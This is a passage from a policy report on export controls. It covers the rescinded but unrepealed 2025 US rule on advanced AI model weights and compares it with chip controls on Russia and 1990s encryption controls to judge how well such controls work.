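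Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office a year later, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, which was still part of the regulations. The department sent a new rule repealing parts of the old one for White House review in February 2026, then withdrew the new rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their deals against the original rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

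The rule therefore left no record of licences, violations or prosecutions from which to judge how well it would have worked. Only a handful of American companies train closed models that large, they know which models qualify, and the foreign data centres that hold copies are large and few. Those companies would probably have obeyed the rule, as software companies obeyed the encryption rules. The licence requirement would not have stopped a spy or a disloyal employee. The rule's security conditions might have helped against them, but those applied only to copies stored abroad, and most of the weights are presumably in the United States.

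### How far the evidence on chips carries over

| Control | What it achieved | What it failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics for Russia, since 2022 | Higher prices, a sharp drop for about five months, and probably a smaller supply since 2024 | Stop Russia from making more missiles and drones |
| Encryption software, 1991–2000 | Several years' delay before ordinary products sold abroad had strong encryption | Keep PGP from anyone who wanted it |
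| Weights of advanced closed models, 2025 | Nothing measurable | Bind any company before the government decided not to enforce it |

Russia's experience supports the main finding about chips, that a control on physical goods can raise prices and reduce supply even when a lot gets through. The price premiums are also similar when measured against world prices. But Ukraine's allies most wanted to limit Russia's weapons production, and its missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month by the end of 2023, according to Ukrainian government estimates cited by Bilousova and colleagues.

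This is less surprising given how few controlled components a missile needs. Suppose each missile contains 200 of them at $100 apiece. Building 115 missiles would then take 23,000 components worth $2.3 million, or about 0.25% of what Russia was spending each month on listed goods. Even if imports fell by 90%, more than enough would remain for missiles as long as arms factories were supplied first, and paying four times the price would make little difference to them.

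Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips at once, and serving it to millions of users takes more. A country that loses half its chip supply can't protect its AI industry just by giving it priority, because the industry was already using most of the chips. Export controls are therefore likely to restrict large-scale AI more than they restrict weapons that use a few ordinary parts. They would do much less to stop an army from running a small model on a few dozen smuggled chips.

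How well controls hold also depends on where the goods are made. China makes its own machine tools and bearings, so Russia could replace Western ones at extra cost. Russia has struggled more to replace advanced integrated circuits. The best AI chips are an extreme case, since even Huawei can't match Nvidia's.
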